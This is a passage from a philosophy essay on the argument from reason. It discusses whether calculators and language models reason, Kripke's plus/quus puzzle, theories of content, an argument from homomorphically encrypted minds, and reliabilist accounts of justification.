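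Rapaport commented on an earlier version of the paper, and Hauser and Rapaport (2005) present their exchange under the same title. Rapaport denies that Cal can count key presses, but he thinks it does something similar when it links the numerals on its buttons to internal states that serve as numbers. He therefore accepts Hauser's conclusion in a minimal sense of "thinking", which requires only one mental ability. He denies that Cal thinks in a maximal sense, which requires most human mental abilities, because it doesn't know what adding is and can't set its own problems or interpret its own answers.

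Rapaport also asks how simple something can be and still do minimal thinking. One of his examples is a cardboard "calculator" with "2 + 3 =" on the front and "5" on the back. He is tempted to say that it doesn't think, and that the boundary lies between devices that carry out a procedure and objects that only have results written on them.

Hauser replies that there is only one sense of "thinking". Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense of the word. He also points out that Rapaport's maximal sense would exclude his cat, even though she knows where her food bowl is.

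The argument from reason concerns people who believe a conclusion because they see that their premises support it. Cal doesn't do this on either view of the word "thinking", so the argument doesn't depend on which view is right. At most, Cal shows that a physical device can get from a question to its answer by a procedure that follows the rules of arithmetic. That casts doubt on premise 4, but a materialist still needs to explain how physical states could have meanings that don't depend on our interpretation.

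*Causes and Reasons* tries to give an example of representation that nobody designed. Birds fly between two rocks in a desert, and their shadows move across the sand. The relative sizes, speeds and directions of the shadows match those of the birds, as the marks on a map match a landscape. The essay suggests that brain states could match things in the world in a similar way.

But a shadow can't be mistaken in the way a belief can. Millière and Buckner (2026) illustrate the difference in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the recent literature. If both flies and bees cause a certain state in a frog's brain, and the state simply represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. To allow for error, many philosophers say that a state represents what it has the *function* of responding to, and that it gets this function from a history of evolution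 or learning. The state also has to guide what the system does next, and the birds' shadows don't guide anything.

On this kind of theory, a materialist can agree with Reppert about computers that appeared by magic in the Gobi desert. They would have no history, so their states would have no functions and perhaps no meanings. Our brains do have a history, which need not include a designer. A further difficulty is whether the physical facts determine which mathematical function a machine computes.

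### Rules that nobody wrote

People build language models without writing the rules the models follow. Engineers choose the general design of the network, and training then gradually adjusts its settings so that it predicts text better. Nobody writes an instruction for modus ponens, and if a model ends up with a procedure like it, researchers have to discover this by examining the trained network.

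One study in Millière and Buckner's survey shows what such a procedure can look like. Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to track variables in simple programs. If a program sets a to 5, b to a and c to b, the network has to work out that c is 5. Early in training, the network relied on shortcuts tied to particular content. Later it developed a method of following the chain that worked whatever the variables and values were. The researchers confirmed this by changing the network's internal states and observing the effects.

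This makes it harder to say that a machine's rationality is only that of its designers, who had no such method to put into the network. A defender might say that the rationality comes from the people who wrote the text that language models learn from. This reply has some merit, since Millière and Buckner describe several theories on which a model's words have meaning only because they inherit it from human writing. But we also learn much of what we know about reasoning from other people. If an ability learned from others were merely borrowed, a student who learned logic from a textbook would be an extension of its author. Hasker would presumably say that the student has insight of her own and the model doesn't, but that claim is about insight and doesn't depend on who wrote the rules.

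### From Dallas to Austin

Wu's network did only one artificial task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for intermediate steps inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first and then its capital, but the model might have gone straight from Dallas to Austin because the two names often occur together.

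To find out, the researchers built a more readable approximation of the model's internal workings. Its parts, called *features*, are patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or capital cities. The researchers found that the word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which, together with features for naming a capital, made "Austin" more likely.

They tested this by suppressing the model's features for Texas and putting in features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". The question still mentioned Dallas, so the intermediate step must have affected the answer.

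We could only imagine changing one of Tran's premises, but here researchers made such a change and observed the result. The intervention supports the view that a state can affect an answer in a way that fits its apparent content, even in a system with complete physical causes. What happened is also hard to describe without mentioning Texas and California, since a list of the altered numbers wouldn't show why "Sacramento" was the appropriate result.

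We should be careful not to conclude too much from this experiment. Lindsey and colleagues also found shortcuts that operated alongside the two-step route, and said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. More importantly, chaining two memorised facts isn't yet applying a logical rule. The experiment shows that the middle step mattered, just as Lacy's premises mattered to him, but we need other evidence to decide whether the model would also avoid drawing conclusions that don't follow.

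### Are language models only matching patterns?

Some researchers deny that language models reason at all. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, describes a model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next word. Training makes these probabilities match those in the data, but it doesn't guarantee that the output will be logical. Højer attributes logical-looking output to corresponding regularities in the training text.

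Højer does propose a way to measure how closely a model follows a rule such as modus ponens. Write κ(y | x) for the probability that the model continues the text x with y. Then for every x and y such that y follows from x by the rule, we require that

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

for some small number δ. The requirement must still hold if we reword x without affecting the logic. A perfect follower of the rule would have a δ of zero. This is a useful test, but it leaves out half of what we want from a good reasoner. A model could pass it and still infer "A" from "if A then B" and "B", which is a fallacy, because the test looks only at cases where the rule applies.

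Describing models as Markov kernels doesn't seem to show that they can't reason. Our circuit with two switches also takes an input and gives each possible output a probability, which is always 0 or 1. Højer can answer that the circuit guarantees a logical result, whereas a language model only approximates one. But people reason without guaranteeing logical results, so occasional failures of logic don't show that a system never reasons. We are more likely to accept an invalid argument if we find its conclusion believable, and Millière and Buckner report that language models show a similar bias.

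*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) discusses abduction, which is inference to a hypothesis that would explain the evidence. If your laptop is missing and there are footprints by the window, you might infer a burglary. You might then think of other explanations, such as a friend having borrowed the laptop, and look for evidence to decide between them. Floridi and colleagues argue that a language model produces plausible explanations because its training text is full of them, but that it doesn't test them against reality. They say a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers.

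The same would probably be true of a person who had read nothing but astrology, and we wouldn't conclude that she couldn't reason. The point about testing is stronger, because a model that only continues a text can't go and look at the broken lock. Floridi and colleagues allow that other systems connected to the model could check its answers, though they think this only confirms that the model doesn't do so alone. But checking hypotheses against the world is only one part of good reasoning, and someone locked in a room could still work out what follows from what she already believes.

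They also claim that a model that writes out steps towards an answer is imitating the way people set out their reasoning and isn't really deducing anything. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring this from the way models are trained. If we conclude that a system only predicts words, on the grounds that it was trained to predict them, we commit what they call the "redescription fallacy". The goal of training explains how the network got its settings, but we need experiments like the one about Dallas to learn what the network does with them.

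Whether the results of such experiments count as evidence of reasoning depends on how much we require. Millière and Buckner describe several accounts:

- On the most demanding accounts, a reasoner changes her beliefs because she takes her premises to support the conclusion, as the taking condition requires. A model without beliefs can't do this.
- Nicholas Shea's distinction is less demanding. It contrasts learned associations between particular contents, such as writing "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", with procedures that work in the same way whatever the content. Modus ponens is of the second kind.
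- Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum add that the symbols must have a sentence-like structure and that the rule must be a logical one.
- Buckner himself has proposed a lower bound that some animals could meet. It requires general procedures that respond to structure, but the representations can be more like maps than sentences.

Our short program fits Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account well, provided that its symbols represent something. Language models are harder to place. Millière and Buckner report a study in which Kim and colleagues (2025) found a general circuit for syllogisms in a language model, though other parts of the network could override it when the conclusion conflicted with what the model had learned about the world. Millière and Buckner see increasingly suggestive evidence that such networks can, at least in principle, meet the less demanding standards for reasoning, but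 they think the case for reasoning in the most demanding sense is still tenuous.

Hasker, who requires rational insight, would choose the most demanding sense. Carrier agrees that existing computers have no such insight, which he says only conscious beings have. He argues that if this is all they lack, the argument from reason has become an argument from consciousness, and reasoning presents no special problem for materialists. I think he is only partly right, because a materialist must also explain what makes a brain state a belief about Socrates, and that is not obviously a question about consciousness. But Hasker can no longer object to machines merely because physical causes fully explain what they do. He has to say what insight adds to a procedure that already responds to what follows from what, and why no physical system could have it.

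## Can reasoning be read off a complete physical description?

If a procedure in Tran's brain responds to what follows from what, there must be some fact about which procedure it is. Some philosophers doubt that a complete physical description of Tran would settle what he is reasoning about or which rule he is using. This doubt threatens materialism itself. A weaker doubt is that the description settles these things but nobody could feasibly work them out from it, which may threaten only our ability to check on other minds.

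### Addition and quaddition

The best-known source of the stronger doubt is Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, explains it with Kripke's own example. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, "quus":

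x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Everything you have said so far fits both functions. If you meant quus, then to go on as before you should have answered 5.

We can ask the same question about a pocket calculator. If it shows 125, it doesn't seem to be quadding. But we can change the point at which quaddition starts to differ from addition. Suppose the calculator accepts numbers of up to ten digits. We can define "late quaddition" as giving the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 10,000,000,000, and 5 otherwise.

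| Numbers entered | Addition | Quaddition | Late quaddition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 | 125 |
| 10,000,000,000 and 1 | 10,000,000,001 | 5 | 5 |

Nobody can enter the numbers in the last row, so pressing buttons will never show whether the machine adds or late-quadds.

Opening the calculator's case helps a little. Many calculators work column by column, as we do on paper. To add 68 and 57, they add 8 and 7 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 6, 5 and 1 to get 12, which gives 125. We would find no part that checks whether a number has reached 57, though a machine built for Kripke's function would need one. But late quaddition needs no extra part, because it gives the same answers as addition for all numbers the machine can take.

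Kripke also considers the case where the calculator shows 5 for 68 + 57. We would say it was broken, but a quadder is supposed to show 5 and would be broken if it showed 125. Whether an output is a malfunction depends on what the machine is supposed to be doing, which is what we were trying to find out. We could ask the programmer, but then the sceptic will ask what the programmer meant by "plus".

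Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, repeats Kripke's two objections to the view that a person means addition if she is disposed to give sums. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too large for any brain to handle. A list of my dispositions includes only the answers I would give, but if I mean addition, there is an answer I *should* give, even when I would give a different one.

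Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function anyone means. He thinks that even God could not find such a fact in your past behaviour and experiences, so the problem is not just a lack of evidence.

### Ross's argument from determinate thought

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, accepts much of this about machines but denies it about people. He argues that some thinking is "determinate", meaning that it has one definite form and no other form incompatible with it. Someone who really adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would, barring mistakes, give the right sum for any other numbers, such as 44 for 22 and 22. Someone who reasons by modus ponens reasons in a way that can never lead from truths to a falsehood, whatever the subject. If what she did fitted some invalid rule equally well, Ross says, her reasoning would not be valid.

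He then argues that no physical process is determinate in this way. However long a machine runs, its outputs fit many incompatible functions. One of his examples is a function that matches addition until some time after the expected end of the universe and then gives answers that are too large by 1. Even infinitely many outputs would not determine which function the machine computes, because a machine can't do everything it does and also everything it might have done instead. For example, its outputs for all the even numbers would fit two functions that differ on odd ones.

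Ross thinks Kripke drew the wrong conclusion. He argues that if nothing physical makes a machine's operation addition rather than quaddition, the machine is doing neither, and only "adds the way puppets walk". But people do add, so Ross concludes that their adding is not wholly a physical process, though it may need a physical medium such as speech.

A materialist could reply that people only simulate adding too. Ross calls the cost of this "astronomical", and Feser spells out four parts of it:

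- It is wildly implausible that nobody has ever added two numbers.
- Mathematics and logic would be in trouble, along with the sciences that rely on them.
- If no one ever reasons validly, neither does the materialist who argues for this reply.
- To deny that we add, we have to know what adding is, and that already requires a determinate thought about addition.

The last two points resemble the older argument that materialists undermine themselves. They make it hard to say that thought has no definite content at all, but they are less effective against the view that thought is definite enough for our purposes. Suppose Tran's rule differs from modus ponens only for premises too long for anyone ever to state. His conclusion about Socrates still follows from his premises, and he would still avoid invalid conclusions in every case he could meet. Ross would answer that Tran's reasoning wouldn't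 be valid, because validity covers all cases. But strictly speaking, validity is a property of arguments, such as the one from "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal" to "Socrates is mortal". We can judge Tran a good reasoner if he reliably accepts arguments like this one and rejects bad ones, without requiring his brain to settle an infinite number of further cases.

It is also unclear how being immaterial would help. An immaterial soul has done only finitely many sums, and the sceptic can still ask whether its past thoughts were about plus or quus. Millikan points out that the problem is the same for an idealist, who thinks only minds exist. Feser answers that Kripke's arguments work against sensations and mental images, which Aristotelians like Ross already regard as bodily, and not against the grasp of a concept. But he claims only that the intellect can do what images can't,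 and doesn't explain what about a soul makes its thought a thought of addition.

### Does the argument apply to people too?

The physicist Robert Oerter objected that Ross treats people and machines differently without good reason. His example is Hilda, who can add. Oerter argued that everything Ross says about a computer's physical states is also true of Hilda's. So if the argument shows that the computer can't add, it also shows that Hilda can't, which contradicts Ross's claim that people add.

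Feser quoted this objection in a blog post and replied by setting out the whole argument. He uses "formal thinking" to mean things like adding and reasoning by modus ponens.

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.
4. Machines are purely physical.
5. So machines do not engage in formal thinking.
6. We engage in formal thinking.
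7. So we are not purely physical.

Line 5 depends on line 4, which both sides accept. To conclude that Hilda can't add, Oerter would need to assume that she is purely physical, which is what he and Ross disagree about. Ross assumes only that Hilda adds, and infers that she isn't purely physical.

Feser is right that the argument is consistent, but a materialist can still use Hilda against line 2. Everything we can observe about her, including her answers and her brain, fits late quaddition as well as the calculator's behaviour does, yet we are sure that she adds. The materialist can say that we have better reason to believe this than to believe that nothing physical could make it true, so we should look harder for what makes it true. This reply leaves line 2 needing more support than a list of functions that fit the same outputs, though it doesn't prove that Hilda is physical.

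### Can a brain event be about anything?

According to Ross, a physical process can't have a definite form. Alvin Plantinga argues that it can't have any content either. His example in *Against Materialism* is the belief that Marcel Proust is a subtler writer than Louis L'Amour, a popular author of Westerns. If materialism is true, this belief is presumably an event or structure involving many neurons. We could measure how many neurons there are, how they are connected and how fast they fire, but we would find no hint that the neurons were about Proust. Plantinga takes the idea from Leibniz, who imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as if it were a mill and finding only parts that push one another.

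He grants that physical things can indicate others. Smoke indicates fire, and some bacteria contain tiny magnets that indicate north, which helps them swim down to water with less oxygen. But a thermostat can indicate that a room is cold without believing it, so indicating something is not the same as having a belief about it. Like Reppert, he thinks the symbols in a computer have only *derived* content, which comes from the people who use them, while a belief needs *original* content, which doesn't come from anyone's interpretation.

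Plantinga thinks we can see that neurons couldn't have original content, not just that we don't know how they could. He compares this to seeing that the number 7 couldn't weigh five pounds, though he admits that the impossibility is less obvious for neurons than in some other cases. Van Inwagen objects that it is equally mysterious how an immaterial thing could think. Plantinga answers that a soul has no parts, so there is no mechanism to explain, and that it simply thinks, as an electron simply has a negative charge.

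This answer avoids one question about souls, but it doesn't explain why a particular thought is about Proust. We can't find Proust by examining neurons, but that doesn't show the neurons aren't about him. We also can't tell a real banknote from a perfect forgery by examining the paper, because the difference is where each came from, which is a fact about the physical world outside the note. A brain event could similarly be about Proust because of how it is connected to him, for example through his books.

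Laurence BonJour, an epistemologist who also opposes materialism, objects to this. When I think about trees, I usually know that I am thinking about trees, and I don't have to investigate the history of my brain to find out. If outside connections fixed the content of my thought, it seems I would have to know those connections first. Since the physical facts inside my head don't fix the content, and I know the content from the inside, BonJour concludes that there is more inside than the physical facts.

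A materialist can reply that we often know that something is so without knowing what makes it so, as people knew that a glass held water before they knew that water is H2O. And when I think "I am thinking about trees", I use the same concept of a tree that I used in the original thought. Whatever connects that concept to trees does so in both thoughts, so my report will match the original thought. This explains why I don't get the content wrong, though BonJour would say that it leaves out my *understanding* of what I am thinking. He may be right that this understanding needs a further explanation, but it is not clear that the explanation has to be non-physical.

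### Causes, functions and hoverflies

On the simplest physical theory of content, a brain state is about whatever normally causes it. This doesn't determine whether a person means addition or quaddition, because neither function causes anything and all the sums the person has encountered so far are instances of both. The theory also has trouble with concepts that apply to exactly the same things. In an example Feser borrows from the philosopher John Haldane, every triangle has three sides and every closed figure with three straight sides is a triangle, so the same objects cause thoughts about "triangles" and "trilaterals". A materialist could distinguish the concepts by their roles in thought, since one leads us to count angles and the other to count sides, but content would then depend on more than causes outside the head.

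Feser also objects more generally to looking outside the head. If we treat the brain and its surroundings as one large machine, we can still ask whether that machine is an adder working properly or a quadder malfunctioning. To meet this objection, a materialist needs a physical account of malfunction.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske offered an account of error based on learning. He argued that an internal state can acquire the function of indicating something. Suppose an animal has a state that occurs when food is near. If the animal learns to approach because the state indicates food, the state acquires the function of indicating food, and it misrepresents the world when it occurs with no food nearby. This explains how a child learning arithmetic could make an error. But the child's lessons include a finite number of sums, all of which also fit late quaddition, an operation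 that matches addition on those sums but gives 5 for some enormous ones. Dretske's account does not yet explain why answering 5 to one of those enormous sums would be an error.

Millikan responds to Kripke's problem by arguing that to mean addition is to have a certain purpose, and that our most basic purposes are biological, like the heart's purpose of pumping blood. A thing's biological purpose is, roughly, what earlier things of its kind did that explains why such things still exist.

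Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one place and darts after passing females. He turns to intercept the female rather than flying towards her. He turns by the angle of her image from the centre of his view, minus a tenth of the image's speed across his retina (in degrees per second), plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is 20 degrees to the right and moving right at 100 degrees per second, he turns by 20 − 10 − 180, or 170 degrees to the left. An inherited mechanism turns him this way without his working anything out, and he has it because it got earlier males to females.

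A "quoverfly" rule is the same except that the male stays still if the image moves at one particular speed that no male has ever met. Earlier males followed this rule too, in the sense that they never broke it. But the exception never helped any of them find a mate, so it doesn't help explain why hoverflies have the mechanism. A male that stayed still when it met an image at that speed would be making a mistake, even if all living males would do the same.

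Human arithmetic is much too recent to have evolved in this way. Millikan answers that learning can give an individual new biological purposes. A newly hatched chick has evolved to imprint on its mother and follow her, though it has no inborn tendency to follow that particular hen. If our ability to learn general procedures exists because such procedures were useful, then a child who learns to add can have the purpose of adding, though none of her ancestors had that purpose. The clause "but answer 5 from 57 upwards" does not help explain why her counting and carrying work.

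This seems to be the best physical reply to the original example, because it supplies the standard that dispositions lack. It is less decisive about late quaddition. The child's success so far depends only on cases she has met, and a critic can say that a procedure restricted to those cases would explain it equally well. Millikan needs the explanation to appeal to the general procedure rather than to a list of its successes. Scientists do explain things that way, but Ross would deny that anything physical picks out the general procedure as *the* one at work. A behavior can also have more than one biological purpose. Lecture notes on Millikan from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish the hoverfly's rule about images from his purpose of catching females. Wind can make him miss a female even when he follows the rule.

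### When does a machine miscompute?

Some philosophers hope to work out what a machine computes without first knowing what its symbols mean. In *Physical Computation* (2015), Gualtiero Piccinini treats a computer as a mechanism whose function is to turn some physical states into others according to a rule. The rule depends only on differences between the states, such as high versus low voltage. The machine miscomputes when it fails to perform this function, as a heart malfunctions when it doesn't pump.

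On this account, a calculator that shows 5 for 68 + 57 is miscomputing if its parts have the function of adding digits and carrying. It isn't a broken quadder, because no part of it has the function of checking whether a number has reached 57. On Piccinini's account, we can also say that the machine's task is only to process numbers of up to ten digits in a certain way, and that addition and late quaddition are both larger functions that include this task. When we say that the calculator "adds", we can mean that it would keep giving sums if we extended it with more columns of the same kind.

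Peter Dillard used electronic circuits against Ross in a similar way. He argued that an AND gate and an OR gate are determinately different, so physical things can have determinate forms. Feser replies that a circuit might be a faulty example of either, and that only the designer's intentions settle which it is. The circuit with two switches and a lamp shows another difficulty. If we take "on" to mean *false* instead of *true*, the lamp means *true* whenever at least one switch does, so the same wiring that was an AND gate is now an OR gate.

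Piccinini can say that the mechanism does the same thing to its voltages under both interpretations. That is enough for a theory of computation, but not for a theory of reasoning. "A and B" follows from "A" together with "B", but not from "A or B", so we can't judge a piece of reasoning until we know which of these a state stands for. A materialist will probably have to add something like Millikan's account, on which what a brain state stands for depends on how the rest of the animal's use of such states has helped its kind to survive.

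For calculators, the relevant function comes from the people who make and use them, so Feser's point about designers is fair. It applies to brains only if natural functions aren't real. Millikan also argues, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, that theories which leave out history can't adequately explain how something unable to do its job can still have a function. A damaged brain region may no longer be able to do what it is for, and we can't tell what that was from its present condition alone.

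If none of these theories works, the argument from reason becomes harder to answer. A belief about Socrates can affect what Tran concludes only if some state of his is about Socrates, and we can call his inference good only if there is a fact about which inference he made. Physical causes would not settle what his states are about or which inference he made. It wouldn't follow that Tran has a soul, because Kripke's sceptic thinks that nothing non-physical settles these questions either. But a materialist could no longer say that a physical account of reasoning lets us judge whether it is good.

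### A mind in code

Suppose instead that physical facts do settle what everyone thinks. Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2025), argued in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that in some cases it would still be practically impossible to work out those thoughts, even for an observer who knew all the physical facts and had the best computers that physics allows.

Her argument uses *homomorphic encryption*, a way of computing with data without decrypting it. In a toy version, you want a company to add 68 and 57 without learning the numbers. You add a secret 1,000 to the first and a secret 3,000 to the second, and send 1,068 and 3,057. The company adds them and returns 4,125. You subtract 4,000 and get 125. *Fully* homomorphic encryption uses a much more elaborate scheme that works for any computation. The result is easy to decode with the secret key, but as far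 as cryptographers know, decoding it without the key would take far too long.

A method takes "too long" here if it isn't efficient. It is efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰. Cryptographers haven't proved that fully homomorphic encryption can resist every efficient attack, but they generally believe that it can, even against quantum computers.

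Simplified, Taylor's argument runs:

1. The physical state of the universe settles everyone's mental states, including their beliefs.
2. A digital computer running the right program could be conscious.
3. It would still be conscious if we encrypted the program and kept the key beside the computer.
4. Moving the key away, even as far as a light-year, would make no difference.
5. Destroying the distant key would make no difference either.
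6. So there could be a conscious mind whose beliefs nobody could efficiently work out from the physical state of the universe.

The third step comes from a thought experiment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which a firm runs simulated people as workers and encrypts them to get their work without their having any experiences. If the decoded output includes thoughtful papers about consciousness, it would be odd to say that encryption had removed the consciousness and left the papers. The fourth step is plausible because otherwise the mind would vanish when the key moved one centimetre too far, or fade with distance although its behaviour stayed the same. The fifth assumes that what someone experiences now can't depend on an event a light-year away that hasn't had time to affect her.

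The encrypted mind could know what it was thinking, and might know the key or the answer to a very hard mathematical problem. An observer with the complete physical state could not feasibly extract any of this. Taylor thinks that we then have to accept one of three things:

- **Mind exceeds reality.** Even someone who knew everything real, physical or not, could not efficiently work out what the mind believes.
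- **Reality computes more than physics does.** Our universe might, for example, be running on something more powerful than any computer we could build within it.
- **Reality contains more information than physics does.** Facts about minds might be part of reality in their own right, even though microscopic physics settles them.

She finds the first option the least intuitive, because an experience seems to need a process to produce it, and under this option the necessary computation would have nowhere to happen. She therefore favours one of the other two, either of which would make strict physicalism false.

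Her subject is consciousness, and several steps in her argument rely on intuitions about it, but she says her main concern is beliefs. One commenter suggested replacing the conscious mind with a simulated robot that draws simple logical conclusions from what its sensors detect. That version is closer to our topic, and it doesn't require us to decide whether a computer could feel anything.

### Rainbows and prime numbers

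Another commenter objected that the argument would also apply to a rainbow. Someone looking at a rainbow knows how it appears, while an observer with a complete description of the air and the light might be unable to compute that appearance efficiently. Yet nobody concludes that rainbows go beyond physics. The physical state still fixes the appearance, even if an outsider can't reconstruct it efficiently. Taylor replied that the rainbow may not be hard to reconstruct, since nothing in it is encrypted, but that if it were that hard, she would draw the same conclusion about it. The commenter answered that efficiency is a limit on observers and is not evidence about what exists.

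The commenter seems right about this. The product of the prime numbers 89 and 97 is 8,633, and that number determines its prime factors. The product of two primes with many hundreds of digits also determines its factors, but no known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time. Reductive materialism is the view that physical facts fully account for mental ones, and it can be true even if there is no quick way to work out the mental facts from the physical ones.

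The encrypted mind also doesn't obviously need any extra computation. The computer has already carried out every step of its thinking, in code. Translating those steps into terms we could understand would take too long, but a woman who speaks a language nobody else knows doesn't have to translate her thoughts into English to have them.

A harder question is what makes one translation of the code correct once the key is gone. With a complicated enough translation, we could describe almost any physical object, even a rock, as carrying out almost any computation. Taylor mentions this problem but doesn't solve it. Millikan's theory suggests that the mind's history matters, including how someone made the program and the key. Taylor resists this because she thinks a mind's present states can't depend directly on the distant past. That view is reasonable for experiences, but if a historical theory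 of content is right, it is false for beliefs. Anyone who accepts such a theory can say that a full physical *history* would settle what the mind believed, and that this history would include the key.

Without the key or the history, an observer couldn't assess the encrypted reasoning. He could change some of the computer's numbers to test whether a premise made a difference, but he wouldn't know which premise he had changed, if any. The reasoning could still be good or bad. Someone who later found the key would discover which it had been, but her discovery wouldn't make it good or bad. Tran's brain isn't encrypted, so the practical difficulty may be much smaller in his case, and we can also ask him why he believes that Socrates is mortal.

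## Is it enough that a physical process is reliable?

An observer could count how often Tran is right without being able to follow the steps inside his head. Perhaps his conclusions are justified if they are nearly always true when his premises are. Reliabilists think so, and they therefore reject premise 3 of the numbered argument, which requires a person to hold a belief at least partly because the premises support it.

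### Goldman's theory

*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) is the classic statement of the view. Goldman wanted to explain justification without words like "reason" or "grounds", which already contain the idea, and allowed himself only notions such as belief, truth, cause and frequency. He first considered some older proposals, including the proposal that a belief is justified if it couldn't be false. But suppose Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. His belief couldn't be false, since mathematical truths are necessary, yet it isn't justified. Goldman thought such proposals failed because they ignored what causes a belief.

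He then noticed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually lead to the truth. Beliefs also seem to be better justified when they are formed in more reliable ways. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, and close looks are more often right.

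Reasoning needs separate treatment, because even perfect logic can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. Goldman calls a process *conditionally reliable* if enough of its conclusions are true when its premises are. His theory has two main principles:

- If a belief comes from a reliable process that doesn't start from other beliefs, such as seeing, it is justified.
- If a belief comes from a conditionally reliable process that does start from other beliefs, such as reasoning, and those beliefs are themselves justified, it is justified too.

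Tran's belief that Socrates is mortal meets the second condition if he learned his premises from trustworthy sources. Lacy's belief about the Spurs doesn't, because his anything-goes rule would lead from truths to falsehoods all the time. Neither verdict depends on whether the process is physical.

Tran also doesn't have to know that his reasoning is reliable. Goldman points out that people often forget their original evidence for a belief and can't defend it when asked, but are still justified in holding it. He treats even "seeing" a simple logical truth as a mental process that happens too fast for us to divide into parts by introspection. For a reliabilist, Hasker's rational insight justifies a belief only if such insight tends to be right.

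Keith Parsons used this kind of theory against Reppert in *The Laws of Physics and the Laws of Logic*. Reppert holds that a rational person draws a conclusion because she recognises it as rational, and that conforming to logic isn't enough. Parsons answers that if some faculty in his head reliably produces the conclusions his premises entail, and only those, then those conclusions are warranted. He says someone can think logically while believing that "Modus Tollens" is the name of a back-up catcher for the Mets. He adds that Sherlock Holmes could notice that the dog didn't bark and conclude that the thief was someone the dog knew, without consciously going through the steps.

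These examples don't quite prove his point. Someone who has never heard of modus tollens may still see that a conclusion follows, and Holmes presumably saw this very quickly. Smithies's toddler, who hears the door and says "Dada!", is a better example, because she probably has no concept of one thing supporting another.

### A reliable clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour's best-known objection to reliabilism, from 1980, concerns a man called Norman. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. He has no other evidence about where the President is. Most people think that Norman's belief isn't justified. *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (Rabinowitz 2006) lists this among the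 three most important problems for Goldman's theory, because it indicates that reliability is not enough for justification.

Goldman had already added a condition to his theory that may help. The believer must not have another reliable process available that would have led him to drop the belief. Goldman later argued that Norman does have such a process. Norman could have reasoned that anyone with such a power would surely have come across some sign of it, and he had not.

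This reply seems reasonable, but it doesn't answer BonJour's deeper objection that, from Norman's own point of view, it is an accident that his belief is true. A defender of the argument from reason could say the same about Tran if his brain merely happened to follow modus ponens. Yet BonJour's objection can't justify requiring people to have a reason to trust *every* process they use, because they would need some process to assess that reason, then a reason to trust that process, and so on, much as in Lewis Carroll's regress.

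Goldman raises a similar difficulty himself. In a world where a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, wishful thinking would be reliable, but the beliefs it produced would still seem unjustified. He suggests that we might count only a process's success in surroundings nobody has manipulated, or count only processes that are reliable in our own world. He admits his intuitions about the case aren't clear.

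### One inference, four success rates

A success rate belongs to a type of process, and any particular piece of reasoning belongs to many types. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Suppose Frank knows that rain makes sidewalks wet, sees wet sidewalks, and concludes that it is raining. He has made 1,000 inferences from a true statement of the form "if A then B" and a second true premise. In 800 of them he used modus ponens, so all 800 conclusions were true. In the other 200 he fallaciously inferred A from B, and 90 of those conclusions happened to be true. His inference about the rain therefore belongs to a broad type that succeeds 89% of the time and a narrower type that succeeds 45% of the time.

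| How we describe the process | Inferences | True conclusions | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning from an "if ... then" statement | 1,000 | 890 | 89% |
| Inferring A from "if A then B" and B | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Inferring rain from wet sidewalks | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Making this inference this morning | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If a justified belief must come from a process that is right at least 80 per cent of the time, Frank's belief is justified on every description of that process except the one that names his fallacy.

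Goldman saw the problem in 1979 and suggested that the relevant processes might be those that work on beliefs with any content, to rule out a process like "believe whatever the Pope says". That would exclude the two narrowest descriptions of Frank's inference, but it doesn't settle which of the other two is relevant. Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that the relevant type is forming a particular belief on the basis of particular evidence, which gives 95 per cent. That makes some sense, since wet sidewalks are good evidence of rain in a town without sprinklers. But it would make Frank's justification depend on the local sprinklers, even if he had never thought about them.

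Following Plantinga, Koons takes the relevant type from the "design plan" of a person's faculties, meaning how they are supposed to work. He adds that a materialist can use this answer too, but would need a natural account of purposes, such as Millikan's.

A defender of the argument from reason may suspect that we choose "inferring A from B" only because we already know it is a fallacy, so our verdict rests on logic and reliability adds nothing. The best materialist answer is probably that we should use psychology to identify the types. If Frank's brain has one procedure that responds to the form of the premises whatever they are about, his success rate is the rate for that procedure. If he has learned something specific about rain, his success rate is the rate for reasoning from that.

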